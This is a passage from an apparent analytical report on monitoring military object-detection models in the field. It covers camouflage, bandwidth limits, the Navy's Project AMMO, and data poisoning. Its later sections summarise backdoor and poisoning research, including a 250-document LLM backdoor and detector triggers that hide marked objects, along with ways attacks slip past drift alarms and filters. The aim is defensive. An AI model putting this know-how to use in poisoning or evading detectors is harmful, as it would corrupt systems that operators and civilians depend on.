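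*AdvDyn* (2026) describes existing infrared disguises as poor at adapting to their surroundings and proposes a patch whose heat signature can change. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) offers its patterns for digital testing and explicitly makes no claim that they would hide anything outdoors. Together, these studies show that designed patterns are a credible threat at short range, but not how well they would work at several kilometres.

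### Why averages miss the change

An enemy can hide the targets that matter most without much effect on a model's overall score. Consider an area with 1,250 vehicles, where rocket launchers make up 2% of the model's detections. The enemy then disguises only the launchers:

| | Vehicles present | Detected before | Detected after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launchers | 25 | 20 | 2 | 80% | 8% |
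| Other vehicles | 1,225 | 980 | 980 | 80% | 80% |
| All vehicles | 1,250 | 1,000 | 982 | 80% | 79% |

The model now misses almost every launcher, but overall recall has fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points. Analysts see 982 detections instead of 1,000, and if launchers had typical confidence scores, mean confidence doesn't change. By the sample-size formula used earlier for precision, analysts would need about 4,900 verified vehicles to detect the fall in overall recall, which would take more than nine years at ten a week.

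Four known launchers would be enough to reveal the problem. If recall were still 80%, the chance of the model finding at most one of them would be under 3%. At 8% recall, it would be about 97%. But a random sample would need about 200 vehicles to include four launchers, which would take 20 weeks, so the team has to seek out launchers.

### What can reveal it

Monitoring by target type is therefore the most useful precaution. A unit could choose the few types whose loss would change a commander's decisions and devote a large share of its scarce ground truth to them.

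A fall from 20 launcher detections to 2 is a warning unless the enemy has withdrawn its launchers, which is unlikely if as many rockets are still landing. The team should also check whether the model misses disguised launchers entirely or labels them as lorries. If it labels them as lorries, the total number of detections stays the same, and analysts still have a bounding box whose label they can correct.

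Disagreement between sensors can reveal a disguise that works on only one of them. Suppose a visible-light detector normally misses 5% of the vehicles that a thermal detector finds on a road, and that share rises to 40% within a week in similar light. New paint is a plausible explanation, and an analyst can check the images for it. The team needs separate results from each sensor to make this comparison, so it can't be done with a detector that merges the two images before producing one answer.

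Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence that a system is working properly when the enemy causes the shift. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Modern Ghana that the effect of the Russian paint would depend partly on whether crews combined it with thermal camouflage. Researchers are also studying attacks on detectors that combine visible and infrared images, as in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026).

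Intelligence about enemy practice can arrive before any statistical alarm. Bloggers posted pictures of the striped lorries soon after the lorries appeared. Once an analyst confirms that a picture is real, the monitoring team can test the fielded model on it the same day. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores may also flag the new appearance, but only if the detector has drawn a box around the vehicle.

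A red team, which plays the enemy, can look for weaknesses before the enemy exploits them. It can edit stored images to add nets, cages or paint, then run them through the model version and threshold in service. The software should mark these inputs so that they don't appear as real targets or enter the correction log. Weekly tests are useful mainly if the team adds new disguises, because an unchanged model will normally give the same answers for the same images. Outdoor trials are also needed, because Woo and Lee's best digital design wasn't the best outdoors. Even then, a good result covers only the disguises that the red team thought of.

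### Whether faster retraining is enough

Moore argued that speed is decisive. If a military needs six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can defeat it again the next day by putting something else on top. Central Command therefore sought software that would let its own analysts build a vision model in seven days or less. Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023) write in *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* that models facing an adversary may need retraining as often as daily. They think leaving this entirely to contractors would be too expensive, so they propose that contractors design the retraining procedure and service members carry it out.

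The reply is that retraining only sets the pace of a contest. In a simple model of that contest, recall is 30% from the day a new disguise appears until an updated detector is in service, then 80% until the next disguise. Average recall depends on how quickly each side moves:

| Days from new disguise to updated detector | Enemy changes every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
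| 180 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 35 | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 76% | 68% | 30% |
| 1 | 79% | 78% | 73% |

Faster retraining helps in this model only if the whole response is faster than the enemy's next change. That response includes noticing the disguise, collecting and labelling images, and testing the result. A unit that takes four weeks to notice and one week to retrain is in the 35-day row, and it gains nothing against an enemy that changes every month. Noticing sooner would help that unit more than retraining faster.

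A shortage of data can also delay retraining. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which any one paint job would work only briefly. Ukraine has plenty of footage. One non-profit has collected two million hours of it from drone crews, according to Kirichenko. American developers may have less access to data. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt, and that approval processes freeze models in time.

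Synthetic images can reduce the delay, as the National Academies also suggested for emerging threats. Stein and colleagues produced 1,080 edited images without photographs of real camouflage, and these recovered about 44% of the lost performance. The image editor was poor at imitating multi-spectral camouflage until they tuned it on 14 pairs of images. With half the training data synthetic, the detector's score on that camouflage rose to 79.8. However, its overall score on camouflaged vehicles was 64.9, compared with 69.9 for the best general version. Preparing for one type of camouflage may therefore reduce performance on others.

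The enemy faces difficulties too. Repainting a fleet takes time, and crews may not learn whether the paint fooled a drone or no drone came. A bold disguise can also make vehicles easier to identify. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped lorry, so developers could train drones to recognise the stripes. But Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on such a pattern might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo.

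Training detectors to handle disguises in general could also slow the contest. When Stein and colleagues covered parts of their training photographs with plain black bars, which don't resemble real camouflage, the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles still rose from 56.8 to 62.6. A detector that relies less on any single feature should be harder to defeat with the next easy change, but they tested only one detector, and no enemy was adapting to it.

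Retraining on more pictures can't help a model tell a real launcher from a dummy that looks the same to the sensor. The unit needs another sensor or evidence of how the object behaves. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, made the same point about American decoys. He asked how to mimic an aircraft's signature and pattern of life, since an inflatable F-35 alone would not fool an advanced algorithm. A monitoring team can check, for example, whether a suspected dummy ever moves, gives off heat or receives supplies.

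## Monitoring at the edge or in a central system

Most of the data needed to check a fielded model start out on a drone, ship or vehicle with a weak radio link. Software can analyse the data there, at the edge, or the unit can send them to a central system. Software at the edge can immediately use everything its platform has recorded. A central system receives only what units manage to send, but it can compare data from across the whole fleet.

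That comparison matters most for rare failures. Suppose a detector mistakes one type of ambulance for an armoured carrier once in every 10,000 detections, and an engineer needs five examples to see the pattern. One drone making 500 detections a month would take more than eight years to collect five examples, while forty such drones would take two and a half months. Most of their crews would see one example at most and might attribute it to the lighting. A central system still depends on someone recognising each error and reporting it.

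Crews and on-board software can detect a local change sooner than a central system. A crew knows within minutes that fog has come in or that a technician has swapped the camera. A central system that charts each unit separately can detect the resulting drop in confidence, but only when the data arrive. If a drone uploads its data at the end of a five-day patrol, software on board could give a warning days earlier. However, an hour of data can reliably reveal only large changes.

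Cruickshank and Kohtz compare the division of work to vehicle maintenance, where units do frequent jobs in the field and send major ones to a depot. They assign monitoring to the field because a model built to detect vehicles from the ground may need retraining whenever its unit moves between countryside and city, which could happen several times in one operation. They also warn that a model running on a contractor's servers needs a connection that a remote site may lack.

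### What a radio link can carry

A drone that films for 12 hours at 5 megabits a second collects 216,000 megabits, or 27 gigabytes. Sending it over a 256-kilobit link would take:

216,000,000 kilobits / 256 kilobits per second ≈ 844,000 seconds ≈ 9.8 days

If the drone flies every day, the backlog never clears. Compressing the video about twentyfold would let the drone send it live, but would remove much of the detail needed to detect small targets. The table compares the full video with smaller types of data a drone could send. The sizes are illustrative.

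| What the drone sends | Size | Time at 256 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 hours of video | 27 GB | 9.8 days |
| All the weights of a model with 25 million weights | 100 MB | 52 minutes |
| 100 whole frames of 300 kilobytes | 30 MB | 16 minutes |
| 500 image crops of 20 kilobytes | 10 MB | 5 minutes |
| Hourly counts of detections, by class and confidence | 10 kB | Under a second |

These times assume that the drone has the link to itself. If other traffic takes nine tenths of it, the crops need 52 minutes.

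Conditions are worse under water. Captain Jon Haase, a Navy programme manager quoted in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, said communication there is limited and sensors struggle to gather detailed information. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone usually has to send data as sound. At an assumed 1 kilobit a second, sending the 500 crops would take 22 hours, and sending the hourly counts would take 80 seconds.

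### Choosing samples on board

Software on the drone can pick out the few images most worth sending. This on-board triage could work as follows:

1. Set a limit for the flight, such as 400 crops and 100 whole frames.
2. Fill the crop allowance with uncertain cases, such as detections near the display threshold and images that an out-of-distribution check has flagged.
3. Keep only one or two crops of each tracked object, so that one parked lorry doesn't use up the allowance.
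4. Choose the whole frames at random, including frames in which the model found nothing.
5. Attach the reason for each choice and, for random frames, the probability of selection.

Reservoir sampling lets the software do step 4 without knowing how long the flight will last. The software keeps the first 100 frames. After that, it keeps the nth frame with a probability of 100/n, and each time it keeps a new frame it deletes one of the stored frames at random. At one frame a second, a 12-hour flight produces 43,200 frames, each with the same 0.23% chance of being in the final sample. If the flight ends early, all the frames produced up to that point still have an equal chance of being in the sample.

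The uncertain crops can reveal unfamiliar objects within minutes of an upload, and they make good training data once someone has labelled them. They can't provide a fair estimate of precision, because the software chose them for being doubtful and so left out confident mistakes. The random frames allow fair estimates of both precision and recall, but they will usually miss a rare object. If a launcher the model overlooked is in view for one minute, there is only a 13% chance that at least one of the 100 frames shows it. Over 20 such flights, the team would expect about three frames showing an overlooked launcher.

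Triage also loses whatever the software doesn't select, unless the drone keeps the full recording. Storing 27 gigabytes is easy, so the drone can keep everything until it lands, and the centre can request more of it. A 30-second clip at full quality would take about ten minutes to send.

The US Navy is buying a similar system. In October 2026 the company Applied Intuition announced a contract to put camera and infrared software on five destroyers, where it will detect and classify nearby vessels. The software sends curated clips ashore for retraining, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026). If it selects only odd-looking boats and doubtful detections, the clips should improve the next model but won't measure how well the current one works.

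### Sending statistics instead of images

A drone can send even less data by summarising it, for example as hourly counts of detections in ten classes and 20 confidence bands. The centre can add up the counts from many drones, draw CUSUM charts, and estimate how far the distribution of confidence has moved, and it could have an alarm within the hour.

Richer summaries are still small. For a network with 512 features, the average of each feature and a table of how every pair varies together take up about half a megabyte, which takes about 16 seconds to send over the link. The centre could then detect some changes in the relationships between features that it could not detect from separate counts.

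If the centre receives only summaries, it can't find out what happened. When lorry detections double overnight, a convoy may have arrived or the model may have started marking shadows as lorries, and the counts fit both explanations. The team also can't relabel counts or use them to retrain a vision model. It has to choose the summaries in advance, so if the software doesn't separate wide views from narrow ones, the centre can't later test whether the zoom setting caused a decline. Summaries therefore work best as a low-bandwidth alarm that prompts a request for images.

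### Downloading everything after a mission

Once the drone lands, a gigabit cable could copy its 27 gigabytes in under four minutes. With the whole recording, people can search for missed targets, run a new model on old video and ask questions that nobody thought of during the flight.

Sending the data on from where the drones land may be slower. Twenty drones flying daily would bring back 540 gigabytes a day, and a ship with a 10-megabit satellite link would need five days to send each day's data. Flying a box of disks ashore could be faster. The total delay is the length of the mission plus the time for transport and labelling. That may be acceptable for drift caused by a change of season but not by a new disguise.

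This method suits a drone that returns every day better than a sensor that stays at sea. In Navy SBIR's *Data Exfiltration and Communication Architecture for Cooperative, Autonomous, Underwater, Long-endurance Sensors* (2023), the Navy asked small businesses for ways to get data back from scattered underwater sensors, which suggests that it lacked a satisfactory method.

Bulk download also loses the recordings from platforms that don't return, and those platforms are rarely typical. Suppose ten drones each pass over ten launchers. Eight fly over lightly defended ground, detect 80% of the launchers and return. Two fly over well-defended ground where the launchers are better hidden, detect 40% and are shot down. True recall is 72%, but recall measured from the downloads is 80%. Sending a small random sample of the recordings during the flight would preserve some evidence from the lost drones.

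### Federated training

In federated training, units improve a shared model without pooling their images. One round has four steps:

1. The centre sends every unit the same weights.
2. Each unit trains the model on its own labelled images.
3. Each unit sends back its new weights, or the changes to them.
4. The centre combines them and sends out the result.

The usual way to combine them is a weighted average, in which w_i is the set of weights from unit i, n_i is the number of images it used, and n is the total for all units:

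new weights = Σ (n_i / n) × w_i

Federated training may not save bandwidth. At 52 minutes each way, a round with a 25-million-weight model takes about an hour and three quarters of link time, and ten rounds take over 17 hours. Sending 500 crops takes five minutes. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four would cut a round to 26 minutes, but sending the crops would still be quicker. Federated training makes more sense when a unit has very large numbers of images or isn't allowed to share them.

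It also requires labels at every unit, and averaging can favour units with more data. If one unit trains on 900 desert images and another on 100 woodland images, the woodland unit's weights count for only 10% of the average. That unit might have done better with its own model. The centre never sees the images, so it can't check the labels or easily tell why one unit's weights look strange. Someone may also be able to infer something about the images from the weights, and a hostile or compromised unit could send harmful weights.

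Federated training doesn't measure performance by itself, but units can score the model on their own verified cases and send only the totals to the centre. The centre should add the totals instead of averaging percentages. If one unit finds 90 of 100 detections correct and another finds 5 of 10 correct, overall precision is 95 / 110, or 86%, while the average of the two percentages is 70%. The totals arrive only as fast as each unit can verify its cases, and any mistakes in its labels will make them less accurate.

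### Jamming and radio silence

Enemies jam radio links, and crews sometimes stop transmitting to avoid being located, a practice called emission control. The drone then needs enough monitoring on board to withhold doubtful outputs by itself. The centre needs a way to tell a drone with nothing to report from one whose reports aren't getting through, such as numbering the messages in sequence so that gaps show how many are missing. Jamming also biases the evidence that reaches the centre, since it is likely to be heaviest near the forces that it is most important for the model to detect.

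When the link returns, the drone may have only a short time to use it. It makes sense to send the counts first, because they take less than a second, then the random frames and then the uncertain crops. A unit observing radio silence might allow a brief burst for the counts but not 20 minutes of images.

Receiving a signal is safer for a drone than sending one. ExecutiveGov reported that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wanted a network for swarms of unmanned vehicles that could broadcast updated commands one way and cope with blocked or weak links. Operators could use a similar broadcast to make drones raise a threshold or stop using a model in snow, without any of them replying.

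Current equipment seems to fall short of what such monitoring needs. Inside Defense quoted a DIU notice saying that available unmanned vehicles often need substantial bandwidth and can't exchange information efficiently. In UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a programme for unmanned systems told developers that computer vision "rarely performs as intended". It wanted precision and recall above 85%, and asked how developers would deliver models over weak and interrupted links. The programme's admission is blunt, but as a buyer seeking better products, it has reason to stress the faults of existing ones.

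### Secrecy rules and allies

Security classification can prevent data from being sent even when a radio link could carry it. Armed forces keep separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and it is usually easier to move data to a more secret network than to a less secret one. A sonar image of a new mine might reach analysts on a secret network but not the contractors who built the model.

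Sending counts instead of images doesn't always solve this. A count showing that a model misses nine in ten mines of one type would be very useful to an enemy. Another approach is to send the model to the data. Engineers pass a new version up to the secret network, cleared staff test it there, and a reviewer decides how much of the result to release.

An allied navy may refuse to share raw sonar data because the data would reveal how well its sensors work, but agree to share test totals. Both navies then have to count results the same way. If one counts a mine-shaped rock as a correct detection because the drone was right to flag it, and the other counts it as a false alarm, their precision figures aren't comparable.

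### Fleets with several model versions

Updates reach some drones weeks before others, so a fleet average can hide a decline. Suppose that in June, 18 of 20 drones run an old version with 80% precision and two run a new version with 90%. If all the drones make the same number of detections, the fleet's precision is 81%. By July, half the drones have the new version, which still scores 90%, but the old version's precision has fallen to 70%. The fleet's precision is now 80%, so central monitoring of the average shows almost no change, even though precision has dropped by ten points on the ten drones still running the old version.

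Comparing model versions in the field can mislead too, because the drones that have been out of contact longest tend to have the oldest model and may also work in the hardest places. As with Maven's updates, the fair test is to run both versions on the same images.

Two drones running nominally the same model version may also behave differently. DIU's *Latent AI — AMMO* describes software that compresses models and adapts them to different kinds of processor with "minimal accuracy loss". Even a minimal average loss could be concentrated on small or faint targets. The log should therefore identify the compressed build as well as the version it came from.

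### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO is the best public example of a pipeline for models on platforms that are out of contact much of the time. Underwater drones survey the sea floor with cameras and side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from echoes. Target-recognition models mark objects that may be mines, and sailors review the images.

Doug Beck, then DIU's director, said that operators of the Lionfish drone used to have to take out its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) adds that software updates depended on the hardware maintenance schedule.

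DIU considered 30 proposals and signed agreements with five companies in autumn 2022. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that their contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. The companies supplied the tools around the models. According to ExecutiveBiz, Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the models.

The five sets of tools cover most of the monitoring loop:

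- Fiddler AI compares new images with the training data and sends alerts when they differ. It also plots image features on a two-dimensional map, where a cluster of unfamiliar images may stand out.
- Arize AI groups similar images to help developers find new targets faster, according to DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO*.
- Weights & Biases keeps track of versions of the data and models, so that engineers can tell which data produced which model.
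- Latent AI compresses models for the drones' small processors.
- Domino Data Lab connects the other tools. One of its executives called it "the glue" in an interview with Axios.

DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* says the company demonstrated its drift detection in secure government clouds, so at least part of the monitoring is central even though the drones run the models at the edge. Domino says its shared workspace meets Impact Level 5, a Pentagon cloud standard for sensitive data below the Secret level, and keeps three contractor teams from seeing data from each other's contracts. This separation protects the data, but someone with wider access has to look for failures that affect more than one team.

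An example in Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* shows why a drone should send more than its low-confidence detections. A model gives an image labelled "plane" raw scores of 2.07 for ship, 0.93 for plane and −1.45 for sea floor, which the softmax formula converts to a 74% probability of a ship. A drone that saved only detections with a confidence below 60% would not have sent this misclassified image. Fiddler's tool colours the parts of the image that pushed the model towards its answer, which may help an engineer find the cause once the image is ashore.

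Bloomberg reported that the drones receive updated models by radio when they surface, so sailors no longer have to lift the drones out of the water. At one byte per weight, a model with 25 million weights would take about 13 minutes to send over a 256-kilobit-per-second link. That is practical for a drone on the surface, although an enemy may see it.

### The 97% cut in update time

Vendors often repeat the claim that AMMO cut update times by 97%. ExecutiveBiz attributes the figure to an official DIU announcement of June 2024, which described the Navy's Integrated Battle Problem exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme official, said that teams at the exercise collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes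 the improvement as a cut from six months to a few days.

Beck said updates took six days in an exercise with the Australians. A cut from six months to six days is 97%, so this may well have been the same event. He gave one to two weeks as the more general figure, a cut of about 92% to 96%. Domino Data Lab (2024) claimed only a reduction "from months to weeks". By August 2026 Domino was reporting two cuts to six days, one in retraining from 12 months and one in deployment from six months. These may be different stages of the work, but the public accounts don't define when the measured periods start or end.

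The large time saving is believable, because removing the postal service and the wait for hardware maintenance could save months even if training took just as long. But the figure comes from an exercise and doesn't show how soon the Navy would notice drift in routine service. If the measurement starts after engineers have labelled images, it leaves out the time needed to find the problem and gather ground truth.

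The Navy has continued to pay for the work. Verdict (2024) reported that all five companies had deployed their parts of the pipeline by April 2024, and Axios reported a $16.5 million award to Domino a year later to extend the work beyond mines. The contract of April 2026 is worth up to $99.7 million, but the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists only $16.6 million for the first year, with four optional years that could extend the work to April 2031. The notice doesn't name AMMO, but Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, links the contract to it and says the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send corrections.

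Published results cover speed and labour more than accuracy. DIU's Alex Campbell told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the sea floor for mines, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the task force involved, said in Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* that the Navy had updated its models while working with several international partners and remained confident in their performance. None of these accounts gives precision or recall before and after an update. A shorter search could accompany either an improvement or a decline in accuracy, because a model that misses more mines also gives sailors fewer images to review.

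## Poisoning through operational data

Images that a drone sends back may help train the next version of its model. Units use this retraining to correct drift, but it also gives an enemy some influence over the new model, because the enemy controls part of what the drone photographs. An enemy could use that influence for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data from which a model learns. Poisoned data change the model's weights, so they can affect every unit that receives the update, whereas a camouflage net affects only the sensors pointed at it and doesn't change the model.

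On-board triage can enlarge the enemy's share of the training data, because the software uploads unusual images more often. For example, 1% of a drone's detections might come from scenes an enemy has staged. If the software uploads half of those but only 5% of ordinary detections, staged scenes will make up about 9% of the uploaded crops.

### Entry points and aims

| Entry point | What the enemy needs | What reaches the training data |
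|---|---|---|
| Staged scenes | Objects placed where sensors will film them | Genuine images of misleading scenes, often with correct labels |
| Labels or operator accounts | A dishonest labeller or a stolen login | Genuine images with false labels |
| Suppliers or edge devices | Access to a contractor, a public dataset, a pretrained model or a drone | Altered images, labels or weights |

Staging a scene requires no access to a computer and can work even if every label is correct. If one marking appears only on harmless vehicles in the training images, a model may learn to classify vehicles with that marking as harmless. But the enemy can't be sure that a drone will film the scene or that engineers will use the footage.

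False labels give an enemy more direct influence, since anyone with a stolen operator account can enter them with ordinary clicks. A compromised supplier is potentially worse, because it may control the training process as well as the data. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* warns that poisoned data rarely stay in one military system, because civilian and military organisations share and reuse datasets.

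An enemy may want to make a model worse at everything or make it fail only on certain inputs. Any decent test should reveal general degradation. A targeted failure may affect only one type of vehicle, or only objects that carry a particular marking, called a trigger. A model with a hidden response to a trigger has a backdoor. It works normally when the trigger is absent, so its average scores may barely change.

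### No documented military case

No case of an enemy poisoning a fielded military model has been publicly documented. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases, all civilian: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, a Russian-linked network that placed material in open sources, and a research study on doses of the drug warfarin. The primer's military chapter describes possible effects.

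The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Hershkovitz notes that poisoning of a logistics or maintenance model can look like "natural drift", and an armed force that discovered an attack would probably keep it secret. Analysts discuss the method openly. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data. Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe data corruption as a possible military strategy now that many armed forces use AI to support decisions.

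### How much poison is enough

Research on language models has found the smallest effective amounts of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

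The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share, so a larger training set may not dilute the poison. Souly's team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which is closer to what a military would do. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it leak data, and that the models tested were far smaller than frontier ones. The attackers could also write whatever they liked in the poisoned documents. A unit that fine-tunes a model on captured documents would face a similar threat, but one that uses only its own staff's reports would be much less exposed.

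Object detectors seem harder to poison. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues ran the most relevant test at TNO, the Dutch research institute, and reported it in *AutoDetect* (2025). They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and fine-tuned pretrained detectors on them. In part of the training set, they added a small patterned patch to each image and changed the labels to "military truck". The attack counted as successful if a detector then labelled objects in patched test images as military trucks. The table shows the most successful patch size at each dose for YOLOv10, a fast detector. F1 combines precision and recall.

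| Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attack succeeded most often against YOLOv3, an older detector, at a rate of 52.2%. Any competent test on clean images would have revealed the damage. The detectors also mistook many unpatched vehicles for trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that for patched vehicles, so the false labels probably did more harm than the patch. The study resembles military retraining in its subject matter and use of pretrained models, but most of its photographs were taken at ground level. An attacker who can alter a fifth of the images and their labels also has far more access than someone staging a few scenes.

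A backdoor is much more reliable when the attacker controls the training process. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tried to make detectors ignore any object marked with a blue square in everyday photographs. One method that only poisoned the data hid 29% of marked objects from a detector called FCOS, 44% from Faster R-CNN and 98% from DINO. When the researchers also changed the formula that guides training, they hid 97% to 98% from each of the three. FCOS lost only about one point of mean average precision on clean images, so a routine test might have missed the attack. The stronger attack hid about 60% to 85% of real traffic signs with physical markings.

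That attack poisoned half the training images. A dishonest supplier could do that, but an enemy staging scenes could not. Still, the 98% result for DINO suggests that some detectors may be vulnerable to poisoned data alone.

The experiment closest to a drift-repair loop is in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026). The owner of a malware classifier retrains it on the files that a drift detector rates most unusual, which people label correctly. The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and adds a hidden pattern to harmless files, hoping that the retrained classifier will judge malware with the same pattern to be harmless.

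The classifier passed 96% to 100% of the modified malware as harmless before any poisoning, and 87% to 100% after 100 poisoned files entered the training set, making up about 0.3% of it. This is little evidence that the poisoning worked. Better evidence comes from another dataset, where a weaker modification fooled the original classifier about 72% of the time and the poisoned one about 87%. That increase took 4,000 poisoned files, nearly 5% of the training set.

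Every file added during retraining was poisoned, whereas a real unit would add mostly unpoisoned data. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made it harder to evade the classifier and the drift detector at once, because the retrained drift detector began to flag the pattern as unusual. The loop closely resembles military retraining, but editing a file precisely is much easier than controlling how a vehicle looks from a passing drone.

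### Defences and what they miss

Provenance records make the other defences easier. For each image, they should identify the sensor, time, place and labeller, and list every later change. If investigators find that someone stole an operator's login, engineers can use the records to remove everything labelled through that account. A digital signature from the camera can show whether anyone has altered the file since. But a photograph of a staged scene has a valid signature, and a compromised camera can sign false images. Blake, in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, recommends checking that incoming data have the expected format and values, but a genuine photograph of a dummy launcher would pass those checks. Blake works for a company that sells them.

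Quarantine keeps new data out of training for a time. During the delay, a second sensor might expose a decoy or a security team might discover a stolen login. A unit can also wait until several flights in different places have filmed a new kind of object before training on footage of it, so that one staged scene can't affect the model. These measures won't stop an enemy who stages the same scene in many places, or one whose deception nobody discovers.

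Outlier checks look for unusual images within the quarantined data. Liezenga and colleagues' AutoDetect compresses and rebuilds each image with a neural network, then flags images with a badly rebuilt region. On their military photographs, it scored 0.94 at separating patched images from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. The patches measured 25 pixels across in a 320-pixel image. In everyday photographs, the same settings did no better than chance on 10-pixel patches, yet a patch of that size produced the 39.4% success rate against YOLOv10. AutoDetect also isn't designed to find a false label on an ordinary photograph.

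A second labeller can find false labels by rechecking a large enough random sample. If 2% of an account's labels are false, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance. Checking every label would still miss a staged scene that was labelled correctly.

A drift alarm is a poor substitute for these checks. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of attacks on models that monitor network traffic, reports that none of the drift alarms coincided with samples whose labels an attacker had flipped. When the attacker added noise instead, only one of 24 alarms for one model coincided with a poisoned sample.

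The most valuable safeguard against general degradation is a trusted test set that contains no operational data. Separate staff should keep it on a separate system. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows why such a set is needed. The experiment used radar images of eight types of military target and added a different pattern of background noise to the images of each type. A model trained on these images scored 99.86% on test images with the same corruption but only 82.18% on clean ones. A unit that split its incoming data into training and test sets would have seen the first score and approved the model.

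A trusted test set will not reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. It also goes out of date as conditions change. Desert photographs, for example, cannot show whether a model works in snow. Adding recent operational images would keep the test set current, but it would also give the enemy a way to influence what the set contains. It is safer for the unit to photograph its own vehicles, or objects it has placed, in the current conditions.

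Comparing the old and new models on the same images can reveal a targeted failure that doesn't show up in the averages. If overall recall rises but the new model stops finding one type of launcher, engineers can examine the training images that probably caused the change. However, an enemy may spread the damage over many updates. If ten updates each lower recall on that launcher by two points, recall falls by 20 points without ever triggering an alarm set at five points per update. The team should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed, well-tested version. Neither comparison will reveal a backdoor if the images don't contain its trigger.

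Some software searches for backdoors directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which was quick but much less effective on large models. They also tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, which worked better but needed much more computing. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), one scanner for object detectors fails when an attack isn't tied to a particular pair of classes, and another defence works only on one family of detectors.

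A positive scan doesn't prove an attack, either. Reese's team found that ordinary training can create "natural" trojans, such as a learned association between cows and grass. An enemy could exploit these without poisoning anything.

Staged release gives the new model to a few platforms first. This limits the damage from a bad update and can expose faults that appear in ordinary use, but it will usually miss a rare trigger. If a trigger appears on one flight in 1,000, a test with five drones making ten flights each has about a 5% chance of encountering it. An enemy can also save the trigger until the whole fleet has the model, so commanders still need a quick way to withdraw the model.

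Further training on clean data does not reliably undo poisoning. In Dunnett's tests, the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases after fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean images. Souly's team found that clean training weakened a language model's backdoor only slowly, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. It is safer to restore weights from before the suspect data arrived and retrain without those data.

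### Filtering or adapting

A filter that removes unfamiliar images will also remove images of the new conditions that retraining is meant to cover. The table shows how a filter that rejects 5% of familiar images and 80% of unfamiliar ones would affect a hypothetical batch of 1,000 images that arrives after the first snow.

| Images | Received | Rejected | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 900 | 45 | 855 |
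| Snow | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Poisoned | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The filter has removed most of the poison, but the model will learn little about snow. Having a person review the 125 rejected images instead of deleting them could recover most of the snow scenes, though the reviewer might also approve a well-staged scene. At two minutes an image, the review would take about four hours.

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) proved that this conflict has no general solution for methods that train a model on a series of datasets and limit how far each update moves the weights. If an attacker can corrupt a steady proportion of the datasets in a way that shifts the data, no such method can guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer. The corruption may look statistically identical to a real change in the world.

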